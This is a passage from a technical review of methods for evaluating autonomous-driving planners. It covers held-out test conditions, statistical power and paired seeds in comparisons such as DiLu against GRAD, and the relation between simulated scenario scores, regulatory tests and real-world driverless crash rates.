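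The researchers then continued training the Boston planner by self-play on a map of Singapore, without any recordings of Singapore drivers, and its success rate rose to between 87% and 94%. Extra reinforcement learning would probably have helped on any map, but the same extra training on Boston scenarios helped much less in Singapore. Most of the gain came from staying on the road, as the share of runs in which the car left it fell from 36.0% to 0.9%. In the main tests, the planner also drove all the other cars, so these results are better evidence about new streets than about unfamiliar drivers.

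UniTraj, a framework for training motion prediction models on one dataset and testing them on another, showed that even strong models trained on large datasets struggle in new cities. Chen and colleagues used the UniTraj protocol with four datasets. The errors below are for MTR and use the same measure as before.

| Tested on | Trained on nuScenes | Trained on Waymo | Trained on SinD | Trained on HetroD |
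|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 2.95 | 4.01 | 16.07 | 21.39 |
| Waymo | 10.43 | 2.28 | 26.34 | 26.49 |
| SinD | 5.14 | 4.26 | 2.06 | 3.71 |
| HetroD | 6.76 | 6.71 | 3.30 | 0.44 |

Each version did best on the dataset it trained on, but some of the differences in score have little to do with driving. Drones recorded SinD and HetroD, while sensors on cars recorded nuScenes and Waymo and often lost sight of other vehicles. Models trained on complete drone tracks did very badly on the broken tracks. The 0.44 for the model trained on HetroD is also too favourable, because it comes from sites the model had seen in training. Its 1.17 at new sites is a fairer comparison, and is still well below the 3.30 of the model trained on SinD.

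Training on the same dataset used for testing does not always give the best results. A Wayformer model trained on Waymo's recordings forecast nuScenes scenes better than one trained on nuScenes (2.67 against 2.99, where lower is better), perhaps because its training examples were more varied.

### A ladder of held-out conditions

These tests can be ordered only roughly by how much each one changes the scenario, because a new density can be a bigger change than a new map that closely resembles the old one.

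| Held-out condition | What success supports | Example |
|---|---|---|
| New seeds | The planner has not memorised particular runs | Planners trained on one PGDrive map failed on maps from other seeds |
| New densities | It works in lighter or heavier traffic on the same kind of road | PGDrive planners trained at varied densities beat those trained at one, even in heavier traffic than either had met |
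| New layouts | Its skills carry over to another type of road | Planners trained on single PGDrive blocks did worse when the blocks were linked |
| New maps | It copes with unfamiliar lane widths, curves and junctions | The Boston planner scored 13 points below the local one in Singapore |
| New traffic models | It does not rely on one style of driver | BehaviorBench's self-play planner collided eight times as often among IDM cars |
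| New benchmarks | It does not rely on one simulator, input format and metric | Diffusion Planner averaged 28 on the CARLA routes |

A researcher should state what each new condition changes. In highway-env, a new seed rearranges the cars on the same road, while in PGDrive it also creates a new map. A planner that succeeds in conditions far from its training can still fail in conditions closer to it. The Parma planner, for instance, handled highways but cut corners on sharp turns at its training locations.

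The most useful test also depends on the planner. A planner that chooses among paths fitted to the lanes on the map already has much of what it needs for a new road, so unfamiliar driver behaviour is a more demanding test for it than unfamiliar roads. Zhang and colleagues trained one such planner on scenarios that varied only the roads and another on scenarios that varied only the other drivers' behaviour. The first passed 73.8% of the test scenarios and the second passed 87.2%.

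A test condition is no longer held out once developers use its results to change the planner. interPlan has been public since 2024, so developers could have tuned their planners on it. Success on interPlan is weaker evidence of generalisation for a planner tuned on it than for one finalised before being tested on it.

### When tuning to known conditions is legitimate

An operator may not need a planner that works everywhere. The planner for a shuttle that drives the same five kilometres each day should be built on everything its developers know about those streets, and a poor result in Singapore would be irrelevant to that route. Local tuning is also practical for driverless services, which have mostly expanded one city at a time.

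Deng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically local-enhancement planner for large-scale autonomous driving*, build such tuning into the planner. A model condenses past traffic in each region into a short summary of how people drive there, and the map stores it. When the car enters a region, the planner adds that region's summary to its input, while the network stays the same. In multi-region CARLA tests, this planner beat the comparison planners on safety and comfort. Deng and colleagues want it to do at least as well in every region as a planner without local information. Testing that goal requires separate results for each region, because a good average could hide a region where the summary makes driving worse.

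For a planner like this, the held-out conditions should be those that can change within its area, such as new days, roadworks, unusual drivers and events. The HetroD forecasts suggest that what a model learns about a place remains useful at other times of day. But interPlan's crashed cars and construction zones can appear even on streets well covered in the planner's training data, and a fixed set of recordings contains few of them. Developers who tune to a route therefore still need fresh scenarios from that route, and if the operator adds a district, they need to test there before relying on the old score.

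## Planning the comparison and counting the runs

A comparison of planners can mislead even on well-chosen scenarios if it changes two conditions at once or includes too few runs. An influential early test in highway-env, from *DiLu* (Wen, Fu and colleagues, 2023), has both problems. It compared a language-model driver with one trained by reinforcement learning on four lanes at density 2, five lanes at density 2.5 and five lanes at density 3. Later papers adopted the same three settings and have the same weaknesses.

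### What DiLu compared

The DiLu driver combines a language model with a memory of earlier runs, as does the KoMA planner that Jiang and colleagues built later. Once per second, the model, GPT-3.5, selects one of five actions: speed up, hold speed, slow down, change lane to the left, or change lane to the right. After a crash, GPT-4, a larger model, searches for the mistake and adds a corrected decision to the memory. The planner compared with DiLu, GRAD, was trained with reinforcement learning.

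Both planners learned only from driving on four lanes at density 2, where DiLu collected 40 memories. GRAD trained for 600,000 episodes according to the main text, but for 600,000 action steps according to the appendix, which would be about 20,000 runs of 30 decisions. A test run succeeds if the car makes 30 decisions without a collision.

On four lanes at density 2, DiLu succeeded in 70% of runs and GRAD in 69%. On five lanes at density 3, DiLu's success rate fell to 35%. GRAD's fell by 85%, which must be relative to its starting rate, leaving about 10%. Wen and colleagues conclude that DiLu's experience carries over to other environments, while reinforcement learning tends to overfit its training environment.

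Lane count and density both changed between those two settings, so the results can't show how much each contributed to the drop. On five lanes, DiLu's rate fell from 65% to 35% when only density changed, from 2.5 to 3. But Wen and colleagues did not test five lanes at density 2 or four lanes at density 3, so the effect of the fifth lane remains unknown, as does whether dense traffic would have lowered the rate as much on four lanes.

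### How many runs produced the 35%

Wen and colleagues describe ten test scenarios per setting, each with its own seed, a number that fixes the simulator's random choices so that the same starting traffic can be recreated. Running each scenario once can only give multiples of 10%, so it cannot produce DiLu's 35%. Twenty runs would fit all three of DiLu's rates (14, 13 and 7 successes), perhaps because the driver attempted each scenario twice. GRAD's 69% fits neither ten runs nor twenty. The appendix mentions five training runs and 24 test episodes per trained model, which would make 120 episodes in total. A result of 83 successes in 120 episodes would round to 69%, but 69 successes in 100 episodes would also fit.

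The count matters because a success rate from a few runs is imprecise. For an observed rate $\hat p$ in $n$ runs, the Wilson formula gives a 95% interval:

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}},\qquad z=1.96$$

If researchers repeated a test many times and calculated a 95% confidence interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true success rate. Seven successes in ten runs give an interval from 40% to 89%, and seven in 20 give one from 18% to 57%.

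Suppose DiLu had seven successes in 20 runs on five lanes at density 3, and GRAD had two in 20. If the planners were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear about 13% of the time (p = 0.13 in Fisher's exact test). If GRAD's 10% instead came from 12 successes in 120 episodes, p would be about 0.007. Whether DiLu's lead is convincing therefore depends on how many episodes GRAD ran, which readers have to guess.

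The GRAD model that Wen and colleagues trained almost certainly did worse in the new setting. Its successes fell from 14 in 20 runs to two in 20, a drop that would be very unlikely by chance (p = 0.0002). DiLu's lead over GRAD in the new setting is plausible but uncertain.

### What changed when LORD ran GRAD again

Ye, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *LORD*, used the three settings to test a new way of rewarding a reinforcement-learned planner. A pretrained model measures how closely the scene matches a description of a collision, and the planner earns more reward the less it matches. The model judges the scene from an image, a video or a text description. As a baseline, Ye and colleagues also trained a planner that earns a constant reward for every step it survives. They ran each planner once on each of 17 seeds from DiLu's code, so every rate they measured is a multiple of 1/17:

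| Planner | 4 lanes, density 2 | 5 lanes, density 2.5 | 5 lanes, density 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAD | 16 of 17 (94%) | 15 of 17 (88%) | 10 of 17 (59%) |
| Constant reward | 17 of 17 (100%) | 15 of 17 (88%) | 9 of 17 (53%) |
| LORD, image | 17 of 17 (100%) | 15 of 17 (88%) | 11 of 17 (65%) |
| LORD, video | 17 of 17 (100%) | 15 of 17 (88%) | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| LORD, text | 17 of 17 (100%) | 16 of 17 (94%) | 10 of 17 (59%) |
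| DiLu | 70% | 65% | 35% |

DiLu's percentages do not match any whole number of successes out of 17, so Ye and colleagues probably copied them from the original paper. *Common Mistakes in Benchmarking Autonomous Driving*, a guide for researchers and reviewers, recommends rerunning rival planners because small differences in setup often make copied scores misleading.

Such differences can be large. On five lanes at density 3, GRAD scored about 10% in the DiLu paper and 59% here, and it beats DiLu's figure here in all three settings. If the earlier 10% came from 20 runs, chance in the test runs alone would rarely produce so large a gap (p of about 0.003). The two versions of GRAD had different target speeds, from 10 to 32 in one and from 20 to 40 in the other, and earned their speed reward over different ranges. These differences or luck in training could explain the gap. The DiLu paper's result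 is therefore evidence that one trained version of GRAD transferred badly, but not that reinforcement learning generally does.

LORD's lead over GRAD is also uncertain. On five lanes at density 3, LORD's video version passed 14 seeds and GRAD passed 10. Even if the video version passed every seed that GRAD did, plus four more, chance alone would produce a four-to-none split one time in eight.

The constant-reward planner's 100% in the training setting may overstate its skill, as with PPO (Attention) in the light-traffic test by Shu and colleagues. It covered 610 metres in 30 seconds, or about 20 m/s, so it probably dropped behind the other cars.

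### Crossing the conditions

Some experiments avoid DiLu's problem by varying one condition at a time. Jiang and colleagues changed the number of lanes at constant density, and Shu and colleagues changed density while keeping three lanes. Huang and colleagues varied density only in the training town, so they could not tell whether dense traffic causes more trouble in an unfamiliar town than in a familiar one.

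A crossed design fills in the missing combinations. With four layouts, two lane counts and two densities, it has 16 cells. The researchers should set density in vehicles per kilometre of lane, and can keep a few cells out of training and tuning:

| Layout | 2 lanes, light | 2 lanes, dense | 3 lanes, light | 3 lanes, dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | train | train | train | held out |
| Merge | train | held out | train | train |
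| Roundabout | train | train | held out | train |
| Intersection | held out | train | train | train |

In this plan, the planner trains on every layout, lane count and density, but never on a dense three-lane highway or a dense two-lane merge. These held-out cells test whether it can handle new combinations of familiar conditions. Testing it on a new layout or density would require keeping a whole row or an additional density out of training. A copy of the planner trained on all 16 cells can again serve as the comparison. Each cell also needs enough runs, which the crossed design of the CARLA-Round study lacked.

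### Reading an interaction

In this invented example of an interaction, the effect of density on a planner's success rate depends on the number of lanes:

| | Light traffic | Dense traffic | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four lanes | 90% | 80% | −10 points |
| Five lanes | 85% | 45% | −40 points |

The planner scores 90% on four lanes in light traffic. Adding a fifth lane lowers the score by five points, and making traffic dense instead lowers it by ten. If these effects added up, the planner would score 75% on five lanes in dense traffic. It scores 45%, so the interaction is −30 points. A test of only the 90% and 45% conditions would show a 45-point drop, and readers might attribute all of it to density.

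Claims about generalisation usually compare how much each planner loses when conditions change, which is an interaction between planner and condition. DiLu lost 35 points between the easiest and hardest settings and GRAD lost 59, a difference of 24. If each of the four rates came from 20 independent runs, the 95% interval for this difference would run from about −14 to +62 points, so DiLu could generalise much better than GRAD or slightly worse.

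Detecting an interaction of ten percentage points takes about twice as many runs per cell as detecting a ten-point difference between two planners in one cell, because the interaction is calculated from four uncertain rates instead of two.

To analyse all 16 cells together, researchers can fit a logistic model:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\text{planner}+\text{layout}+\text{lanes}+\text{density}+\text{interactions}+u_{\text{training run}}+w_{\text{starting traffic}}$$

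Here $p$ is the probability of success and $p/(1-p)$ is the odds. The interaction terms include planner with density, planner with layout, and lanes with density. The last two terms, called random effects, allow for some training runs being better than others and some starts being harder. Mobility Engineering Technology's *The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and Evaluation* describes this approach in defence testing, where a system may perform better on some days than on others. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, use such models on AI benchmarks to separate sources of variation and estimate how hard each test item is. In a driving test, these estimates could reveal starts from which nearly every planner crashes.

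An interaction can appear on one scale but not on another. If one planner's success rate falls from 95% to 79% and another's from 70% to 32%, they lose 16 and 38 points, but the odds of success fall to a fifth in both cases, so the logistic model would show no interaction. Researchers should therefore report the success rates alongside the model's results and say which scale their claim uses. They should also take care with cells in which a planner never fails, such as LORD's 17 out of 17, because the estimated odds become infinite. A Bayesian version of the model can keep these estimates finite.

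### How many runs a difference requires

The number of runs depends mostly on the smallest difference that matters. For true success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, each planner needs about

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

runs in a cell. This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level, if the runs are independent.

| True success rates | Runs per planner and cell |
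|---|---|
| 35% and 10% | 40 |
| 70% and 50% | 90 |
| 90% and 80% | 200 |
| 95% and 90% | 430 |
| 99% and 98% | 2,300 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many runs. Twenty runs per planner would have been too few even for the large gap that the DiLu paper reported.

Small tests remain common in highway-env. In *Steins;Gate Drive*, Qiu and Schotten (2026) tested a language-model planner on ten seeds per configuration, with 20 steps per run. They tried five settings for how long the planner reuses a forecast, and it avoided collisions in all ten runs at each setting. They note that the 95% interval for ten out of ten is 72.2% to 100%, and they do not claim that their planner is safer than others. The five settings used the same seeds, so counting them as 50 independent runs would overstate the evidence. *Are LLMs The Way Forward?* (2025) uses 100 runs by default.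 At an observed rate of 80%, 100 runs give a 95% interval of 71% to 87%, while ten runs give 49% to 94%.

Testing two planners 200 times in each of 16 cells takes 6,400 runs. This is practical for a small network in a fast simulator, but slow for a language model. DiLu needs five to ten seconds per decision, so its 3,200 runs of 30 decisions would take between 130 and 270 hours on one machine if none ended early.

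About 13 runs per planner in each of the 16 cells could be enough to distinguish a planner that averages 90% across all cells from one that averages 80%, but too few to show much about how the planners compare in any single cell.

### Giving every planner the same starts

Researchers can compare planners more precisely with the same number of runs by using the same seeds for all of them, so that every planner faces the same starts. If the seeds are drawn separately for 20 runs on five lanes at density 3, one planner might get two starts with a car barely a metre ahead, and another might get six.

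Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, gives the general result. For $n$ seeds, the variance of the estimated difference between systems $A$ and $B$ is

$$\mathrm{Var}_{\text{paired}}=\mathrm{Var}_{\text{independent}}-\frac{2}{n}\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)$$

where the covariance is positive if both systems tend to do well on the same seeds. If their scores vary equally and have correlation $\rho$, pairing is worth as much as multiplying the number of runs by $1/(1-\rho)$.

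Sharma tested this in an economic simulator with 22 shared seeds. The correlations ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. For one measure of inequality, the estimated effect of a policy was −0.039, with an interval from −0.052 to −0.027 when the analysis paired the runs. Treating the same runs as independent widened the interval to between −0.097 and 0.018, which includes zero.

An invented driving example shows how pairing works with successes and failures. Two planners drive from the same 100 starts:

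| | Planner B succeeds | Planner B fails |
|---|---|---|
| Planner A succeeds | 76 | 14 |
| Planner A fails | 4 | 6 |

Planner A succeeds in 90 runs and planner B in 80, from the same starts. Only the 18 starts where one succeeds and the other fails help decide which is better. A succeeds in 14 of these and B in 4, which gives p = 0.03, while an analysis that ignored the pairing would give about 0.07. The correlation between their outcomes is one third, so distinguishing a 90% success rate from 80% takes about 135 runs with pairing, instead of 200 without it.

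Pairing runs by seed may help less with driving planners than it did with Sharma's policies. Two runs with the same seed start with the cars in the same places, but the traffic responds to the ego vehicle, so the runs can soon differ widely. If the two planners' results are uncorrelated across seeds, pairing brings no gain, and if the correlation is negative, pairing makes the estimated difference less precise. The same seed also produces different traffic in different cells, such as four lanes and five lanes, so researchers should pair planners within each cell.

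### Variation between training runs

Repeated tests of one trained planner measure how its success varies with the traffic, but they don't show how the planner would perform if the developers retrained it. Training starts from random values and presents examples in random order, so the same code and data can produce planners that drive differently.

Codevilla, Santana and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, trained the same imitation planner 12 times and tested it in CARLA. They call the figures below "variance" but describe them as how much the success rate can change. Pre-training means part of the network had already learned from ordinary photographs.

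| Traffic | Without pre-training | With pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 23% | 4% |
| Regular | 26% | 12% |
| Dense | 42% | 38% |

Pre-training nearly removed the variation on empty roads but hardly reduced it in dense traffic. A density test with a single trained planner is therefore least reliable where traffic is heaviest. Two of the trained planners also failed in different ways. One hit other vehicles more often, while the other tended to stop without cause and run out of time.

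In a separate table, Codevilla and colleagues report three runs in each condition because CARLA itself behaved unpredictably. The standard deviations for their main planner were at most eight points. A reader who saw only this table could easily underestimate how much the result depends on training. For an older benchmark, they reported the best of five training seeds, which favours methods whose results vary a lot between seeds.

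Klingner (2022), in *On the Choice of Data for Efficient Training and Validation*, found that scores in a later version of CARLA varied both between training runs and between repeated tests of the same driver. Two training runs that differed only in their seed ended with driving scores of 26.3 and 17.5 out of 100. A hand-written expert driver averaged 46.8 over three tests on the same ten routes, with a standard deviation of 7.2. Because the expert involves no training, that variation came from the simulation alone.

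Forecast error may not show which training run went well. *Sequence of Expert* (2025) reports that three training runs of one planner had almost the same open-loop loss but substantially different closed-loop scores.

Variation between training runs can also be very small. On NAVSIM, where testing the same model twice gives the same score, three training runs of *CLOVER* (2026) differed by less than 0.02 points out of 100. Five training runs of *ExecDiffuser* ranged from 92.2 to 92.9, with a standard deviation of 0.29, so two single runs would typically differ by about 0.4 points. *NativeDrive* (2026) reports an average gain of 0.41 points from one change to its training, with a gain for each of the three seeds. That consistency is encouraging, but it would still occur one time in eight if the change had no effect. No single allowance for variation between training runs would suit all these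 planners, so researchers need to measure it for each one.

The best way to divide up a fixed number of test runs depends on the claim. A company that wants to know how one finished planner drives should put all its runs into that planner. A paper that claims one training method is better than another needs several trained copies of each planner. Suppose a method has an average success rate of 85%, and its trained copies have true rates that vary with a standard deviation of five points:

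| Trained copies | Test runs per copy | Total test runs | Standard error for the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200 | 5.6 points |
| 5 | 40 | 200 | 3.4 points |
| 10 | 20 | 200 | 3.0 points |
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 5.0 points |

Running 200 tests in total across five separately trained copies of a planner reveals more about the method than running 10,000 tests on one copy. For a language-model driver such as DiLu, the equivalent of retraining is rebuilding its memory from different runs.

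Three copies are a common minimum. *Common Mistakes in Benchmarking Autonomous Driving* describes one CARLA benchmark that needed three training seeds, each tested three times, to keep chance from dominating the results. It also notes that single-seed results have become more common again. But three copies give a poor estimate of their own spread. The 95% interval for their average extends 2.5 standard deviations to each side, compared with 1.2 for five and 0.7 for ten. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) used three copies for easy driving in MetaDrive, five for medium and ten for hard. Each copy drove the same 50 starts, but these came from the training scenarios.

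Researchers should not count related results as independent runs. Huang and colleagues' 30 runs at each density came from three trained copies, each tested on the same ten routes. If differences between copies accounted for a fifth of the variation in success, the 30 runs would be about as informative as 11 independent ones, before allowing for the repeated routes. Li and colleagues explain a similar problem in their tests of MOVER on recorded scenes. One version had 18 predicted collisions and another had 29, in 15,357 checks each. Treating the collisions as independent gives p = 0.14 for the difference, but consecutive checks share a scene and one bad plan can count several times, so the evidence for a difference is weaker than that p-value suggests.

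### Sixteen tests and one false alarm

If two planners are equally good everywhere and a researcher compares them separately in 16 cells at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1-0.95^{16}=0.56$$

assuming the tests are independent. The researcher would more likely than not find a "significant" difference somewhere, perhaps at the dense roundabout, and could easily invent a reason for it afterwards. LORD's comparison has a milder form of this problem. Its three versions and two unfamiliar settings allow six comparisons with GRAD, and the 14 successes against ten are the largest gap among them.

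The Bonferroni correction, the simplest, divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 16 tests, a difference counts as significant only if its p-value is below about 0.003, and separating 90% from 80% then takes around 360 runs per planner and cell instead of 200. Holm's method gives the same protection and detects somewhat more real differences. It compares the smallest p-value with 5% divided by 16, the next with 5% divided by 15, and so on until a p-value is above its threshold.

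Researchers need fewer runs if they choose one main comparison before the test, such as the average difference between two planners over the four held-out cells. They can then test that comparison at the full 5% significance level. They can still look for surprising results in individual cells, but should confirm any they find with new seeds.

### What to report

A reader can check a comparison across densities, lane counts and layouts if the report states:

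- the layout, number of lanes, measured density and run length in each cell, with the simulator release and task version
- which cells the developers used for training or tuning, and which they held out
- the number of trained copies of each planner, and how the developers chose the version they tested
- the number of different starts in each cell and of repeats from each start, with results as counts ("14 of 20") as well as percentages
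- whether all planners had the same starts, with the result for each start so that others can make the paired comparison
- intervals for the success rates and for the differences between planners, including any difference in how much they lose in new conditions
- how the analysis handled runs that shared a trained copy or a start
- the main comparison chosen in advance, the number of other comparisons and any correction for them
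- which scores the researchers measured and which they copied, with the speeds, rewards and amount of training for each rival planner
- how many runs they excluded, and why

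## From scenario scores to claims about road safety

A success rate describes a fixed list of scenarios, while a crash rate is the number of crashes per kilometre or mile of ordinary driving. More runs make the success rate more precise but don't turn it into a crash rate, because the list rarely matches the mix of situations on the road. Val14's average, for example, gives starting a left turn (100 scenarios) nearly seven times the weight of following another vehicle (15 scenarios), although drivers surely spend far more time following.

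### Weighting scores by the traffic a car will meet

Suppose planner A succeeds in 95% of runs in light traffic and 60% in dense traffic, while planner B succeeds in 88% and 80%. To estimate how each would do in a particular service, multiply its success rate $p_c$ in each condition by the share $w_c$ of driving in that condition, and add up the results:

$$\text{expected success}=\sum_c w_c\,p_c$$

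If $d$ is the share of dense traffic, A's expected success rate is (95 − 35$d$)% and B's is (88 − 8$d$)%. The two are equal when $d$ is 7/27, or about 26%.

| Share of dense traffic | Planner A | Planner B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91.5% | 87.2% |
| 26% | 85.9% | 85.9% |
| 50% | 77.5% | 84.0% |

B would score 6.5 points higher in a test with equal numbers of light and dense runs, but it would be the wrong choice for a car that drives mostly on quiet roads.

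The weights must be in the same unit as the success rate. If every run lasts 15 seconds, the weights should be shares of driving time, and if every run covers the same length of road, they should be shares of distance. Suppose traffic moves at 20 m/s when light and 5 m/s when dense. A car that spends half its time in dense traffic covers only 20% of its distance there. Weighting by time puts B ahead, 84.0% to 77.5%, while weighting by distance puts A ahead, 88.0% to 86.4%.

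Researchers can estimate the weights from recordings of human drivers on the planned routes at the planned hours, or from roadside counts. They need the frequency of each combination of conditions. If 30% of driving is in dense traffic and 10% is at merges, dense merges could make up anywhere from 0% to 10% of driving. Untested conditions have no score to weight, so researchers can only give the planner's overall success rate as a range. If 5% of driving is in untested conditions and the planner succeeds in 90% of the rest, its overall success rate could be anywhere from 85.5% to 90.5%.

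### What a record without failures can rule out

If a planner fails in a share $p$ of runs, the chance that it gets through $N$ independent runs without a failure is $(1-p)^N$. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record:

$$p_{\text{upper}}=1-0.05^{1/N}\approx\frac{3}{N}$$

By the rule of three, a planner with no failures on Val14's 1,118 scenarios could still have a true failure rate of up to about 3/1,118 at 95% confidence, which is 0.27% per scenario, or one in about 370. The three comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. Running the planner on the same scenarios again would not lower this bound, because the repeated runs are not independent.

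The distances driven are tiny by the standards of road safety. Val14's 1,118 runs last 15 seconds each, which adds up to 4.7 hours of driving, or about 168 kilometres at 10 m/s. If those kilometres were representative of ordinary driving, a run of tests without a crash would only rule out crash rates above about one per 56 kilometres. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, reports that human drivers in four American urban areas had 4.06 police-reported crash involvements per million miles, or about one per 400,000 kilometres. A perfect Val14 record would therefore be compatible with a crash rate about 7,000 times the human rate.

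The rule also gives an estimate of how far a car must drive without a crash to show that it crashes less often than human drivers. With the human crash rates from Teoh and colleagues, that distance is about 0.7 million miles for police-reported crashes, 2 million for injury crashes and 136 million for fatal ones.

### From failures per scenario to crashes per kilometre

A crash rate depends on how often a car meets each situation as well as on how often it fails there. If a car meets situation $s$ on average $f_s$ times per kilometre and crashes in a share $p_s$ of those encounters, then

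$$\text{crashes per kilometre}=\sum_s f_s\,p_s$$

If a planner crashes in 0.27% of sharp cut-ins and drivers cut in that sharply once every 1,000 kilometres, the planner will have 2.7 such crashes per million kilometres, roughly the human rate for all crashes. If drivers do so every 10 kilometres, it will have 270. The simulated result is the same in both cases, so distinguishing them requires exposure data, meaning records of how often each situation occurs.

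Failure rates on deliberately hard scenarios don't translate directly into failure rates on the road, because designers choose these scenarios for difficulty, not frequency. A 30% failure rate on interPlan's construction zones and crash sites is little guide to failures per kilometre unless someone also counts how often cars meet such obstacles. Researchers can relate the two rates if they know how the scenarios were selected. Suppose they drew 100,000 scenes at random from ordinary driving and made the 1,000 most difficult into a hard set. Those scenes represent 1% of driving, so a 10% failure rate on them adds 0.1 percentage points to the overall rate. The researchers would still need to test the planner on the other 99%. This calculation doesn't work for a method like *ScenePilot*, which steers another car to provoke a collision, since nobody knows how often real drivers behave that way.

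Scenario scores and crash statistics also count different events. nuPlan lowers a planner's score for at-fault collisions, whereas crash statistics usually count every crash a vehicle is involved in. Of the 64 Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues analysed, 13 were two-vehicle crashes in which another vehicle rear-ended the Waymo car. nuPlan's collision term would not count these.

### What regulators ask for

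UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. It took effect in January 2021 with a limit of 60 km/h. The 2023 version (United Nations, *UN Regulation No. 157*) raises the limit to 130 km/h and allows systems that change lanes.

The regulation requires that the system cause no collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable", rather than setting a minimum success rate. Its guidance describes three critical situations, in which another vehicle cuts in, a vehicle ahead leaves the lane and reveals an obstacle, or the vehicle ahead brakes hard. A collision counts as preventable if a simulated careful driver would have avoided it. In one of two suggested models, this driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start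 braking, then reaches full braking of about 7.6 m/s² over 0.6 seconds. If the ego vehicle is closing on the other car at 10 m/s, the gap shrinks by 11.5 metres before the model driver brakes and by about 21 metres before the speeds match. At this closing speed, a collision with a car that starts to cut in 15 metres ahead is therefore unpreventable under this model. Benchmarks could also separate preventable from unpreventable collisions, since many of the worst results on Val14 come from situations that no planner could have handled.

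The approval authority chooses the exact speeds and distances for the track tests, including some in the difficult range. Tests on public roads follow:

| Subject | Requirement for the road test |
|---|---|
| Traffic | Free flow, light congestion (average speed above 55 km/h) and heavy congestion (15 to 55 km/h), where the system is designed for them |
| Other vehicles merging | Mandatory at entry lanes, and at ending lanes in free flow and light congestion; ten repetitions recommended in heavy congestion |
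| The system itself merging | For systems that change lanes, mandatory at motorway entries and ending lanes, with at least five repetitions at lane ends in heavy congestion |
| Duration | All mandatory scenarios, plus either 5 hours in heavy congestion and, where applicable, 10 in free flow, or 16 hours in total |

Regulation 157 defines congestion by speed and by how much the surrounding vehicles affect the system, so its categories cannot be converted directly into vehicles per kilometre. It lists the number of lanes only as an additional parameter that testers may vary. It includes roundabouts and intersections among the extra cases an authority may assess, mainly to check what happens when the road stops being suitable for the system.

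Sixteen hours at 100 km/h covers 1,600 kilometres. By the rule of three, driving that distance without a crash rules out only crash rates above one per 530 kilometres. The road test supplements the track tests and an audit of the manufacturer's safety documents, and is not meant to measure a crash rate.

Newer UN rules extend to systems that do all the driving. The UN's vehicle forum adopted them on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). They consist of a global technical regulation and a UN Regulation, provisionally numbered 185. The UN Regulation is not yet in force. Under a treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, countries have six months to object, and the regulation will be blocked only if more than a fifth of them object. It could therefore take effect at the end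 of January 2027.

The global regulation requires a safety management system, a combination of virtual, track and road tests, a documented safety case and monitoring after deployment, according to the summary of the proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. A drafting paper listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project* covers how to derive the required skills and scenarios from the operating domain, the conditions in which the manufacturer intends the system to drive. Under that approach, where the car will operate determines which traffic levels, lane layouts and merges are relevant. For example, a city taxi would encounter roundabouts that a motorway system never would.

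*Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (王, 2026) reports that China is preparing a binding national standard that adds standardised test scenarios to this approach. The EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles, which the Commission amended in March 2026, also rely heavily on traffic scenarios.

ISO 34502, a voluntary international standard from 2022, gives developers a scenario-based process for evaluating automated driving on limited-access highways. Each scenario combines the road's shape, including its lanes and whether it is a main carriageway or a merge, with the ego vehicle's manoeuvre and the movements of nearby vehicles. The standard gives guidance on covering these combinations but does not set a single score to reach.

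### Crash rates of driverless taxis

Driverless services now cover enough distance for direct estimates of some crash rates. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. It estimates that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes and 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than average human drivers would have had over the same distance. The comparison covers surface streets only, because Waymo has driven too little on freeways. For the main types of injury crash, it gives these counts:

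| Type of crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front to rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Sideways contact between vehicles | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Teoh and colleagues provide an independent check, although they rely on Waymo's mileage figures. They read the reports of 736 crashes involving automated vehicles and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. In about 50 million driverless miles through 2024, Waymo had 64 such crashes, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. Its cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often. Other vehicles hit them from behind 40% less often, but the 95% interval runs from 65% less often to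 3% more often.

Results for individual crash types are unreliable when they rest on few crashes. For crashes with cyclists, Teoh and colleagues found a rate 19% above the human one, but this was based on three crashes, and the interval ran from 62% lower to 269% higher. Waymo's longer record strongly suggests that its rate of cyclist crashes is below the human one. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes, but a fleet with the human rate of fatal crashes would also have had none in 50 million miles about a third of the time. A count of zero can be informative if the distance is long enough. Waymo reports no serious-injury crashes in Los Angeles over 67.1 million miles, which puts the upper bound on the rate at 0.045 per million miles, well below the human benchmark of 0.15. That count could still rise, because Waymo leaves a crash out of this category until it obtains the police report.

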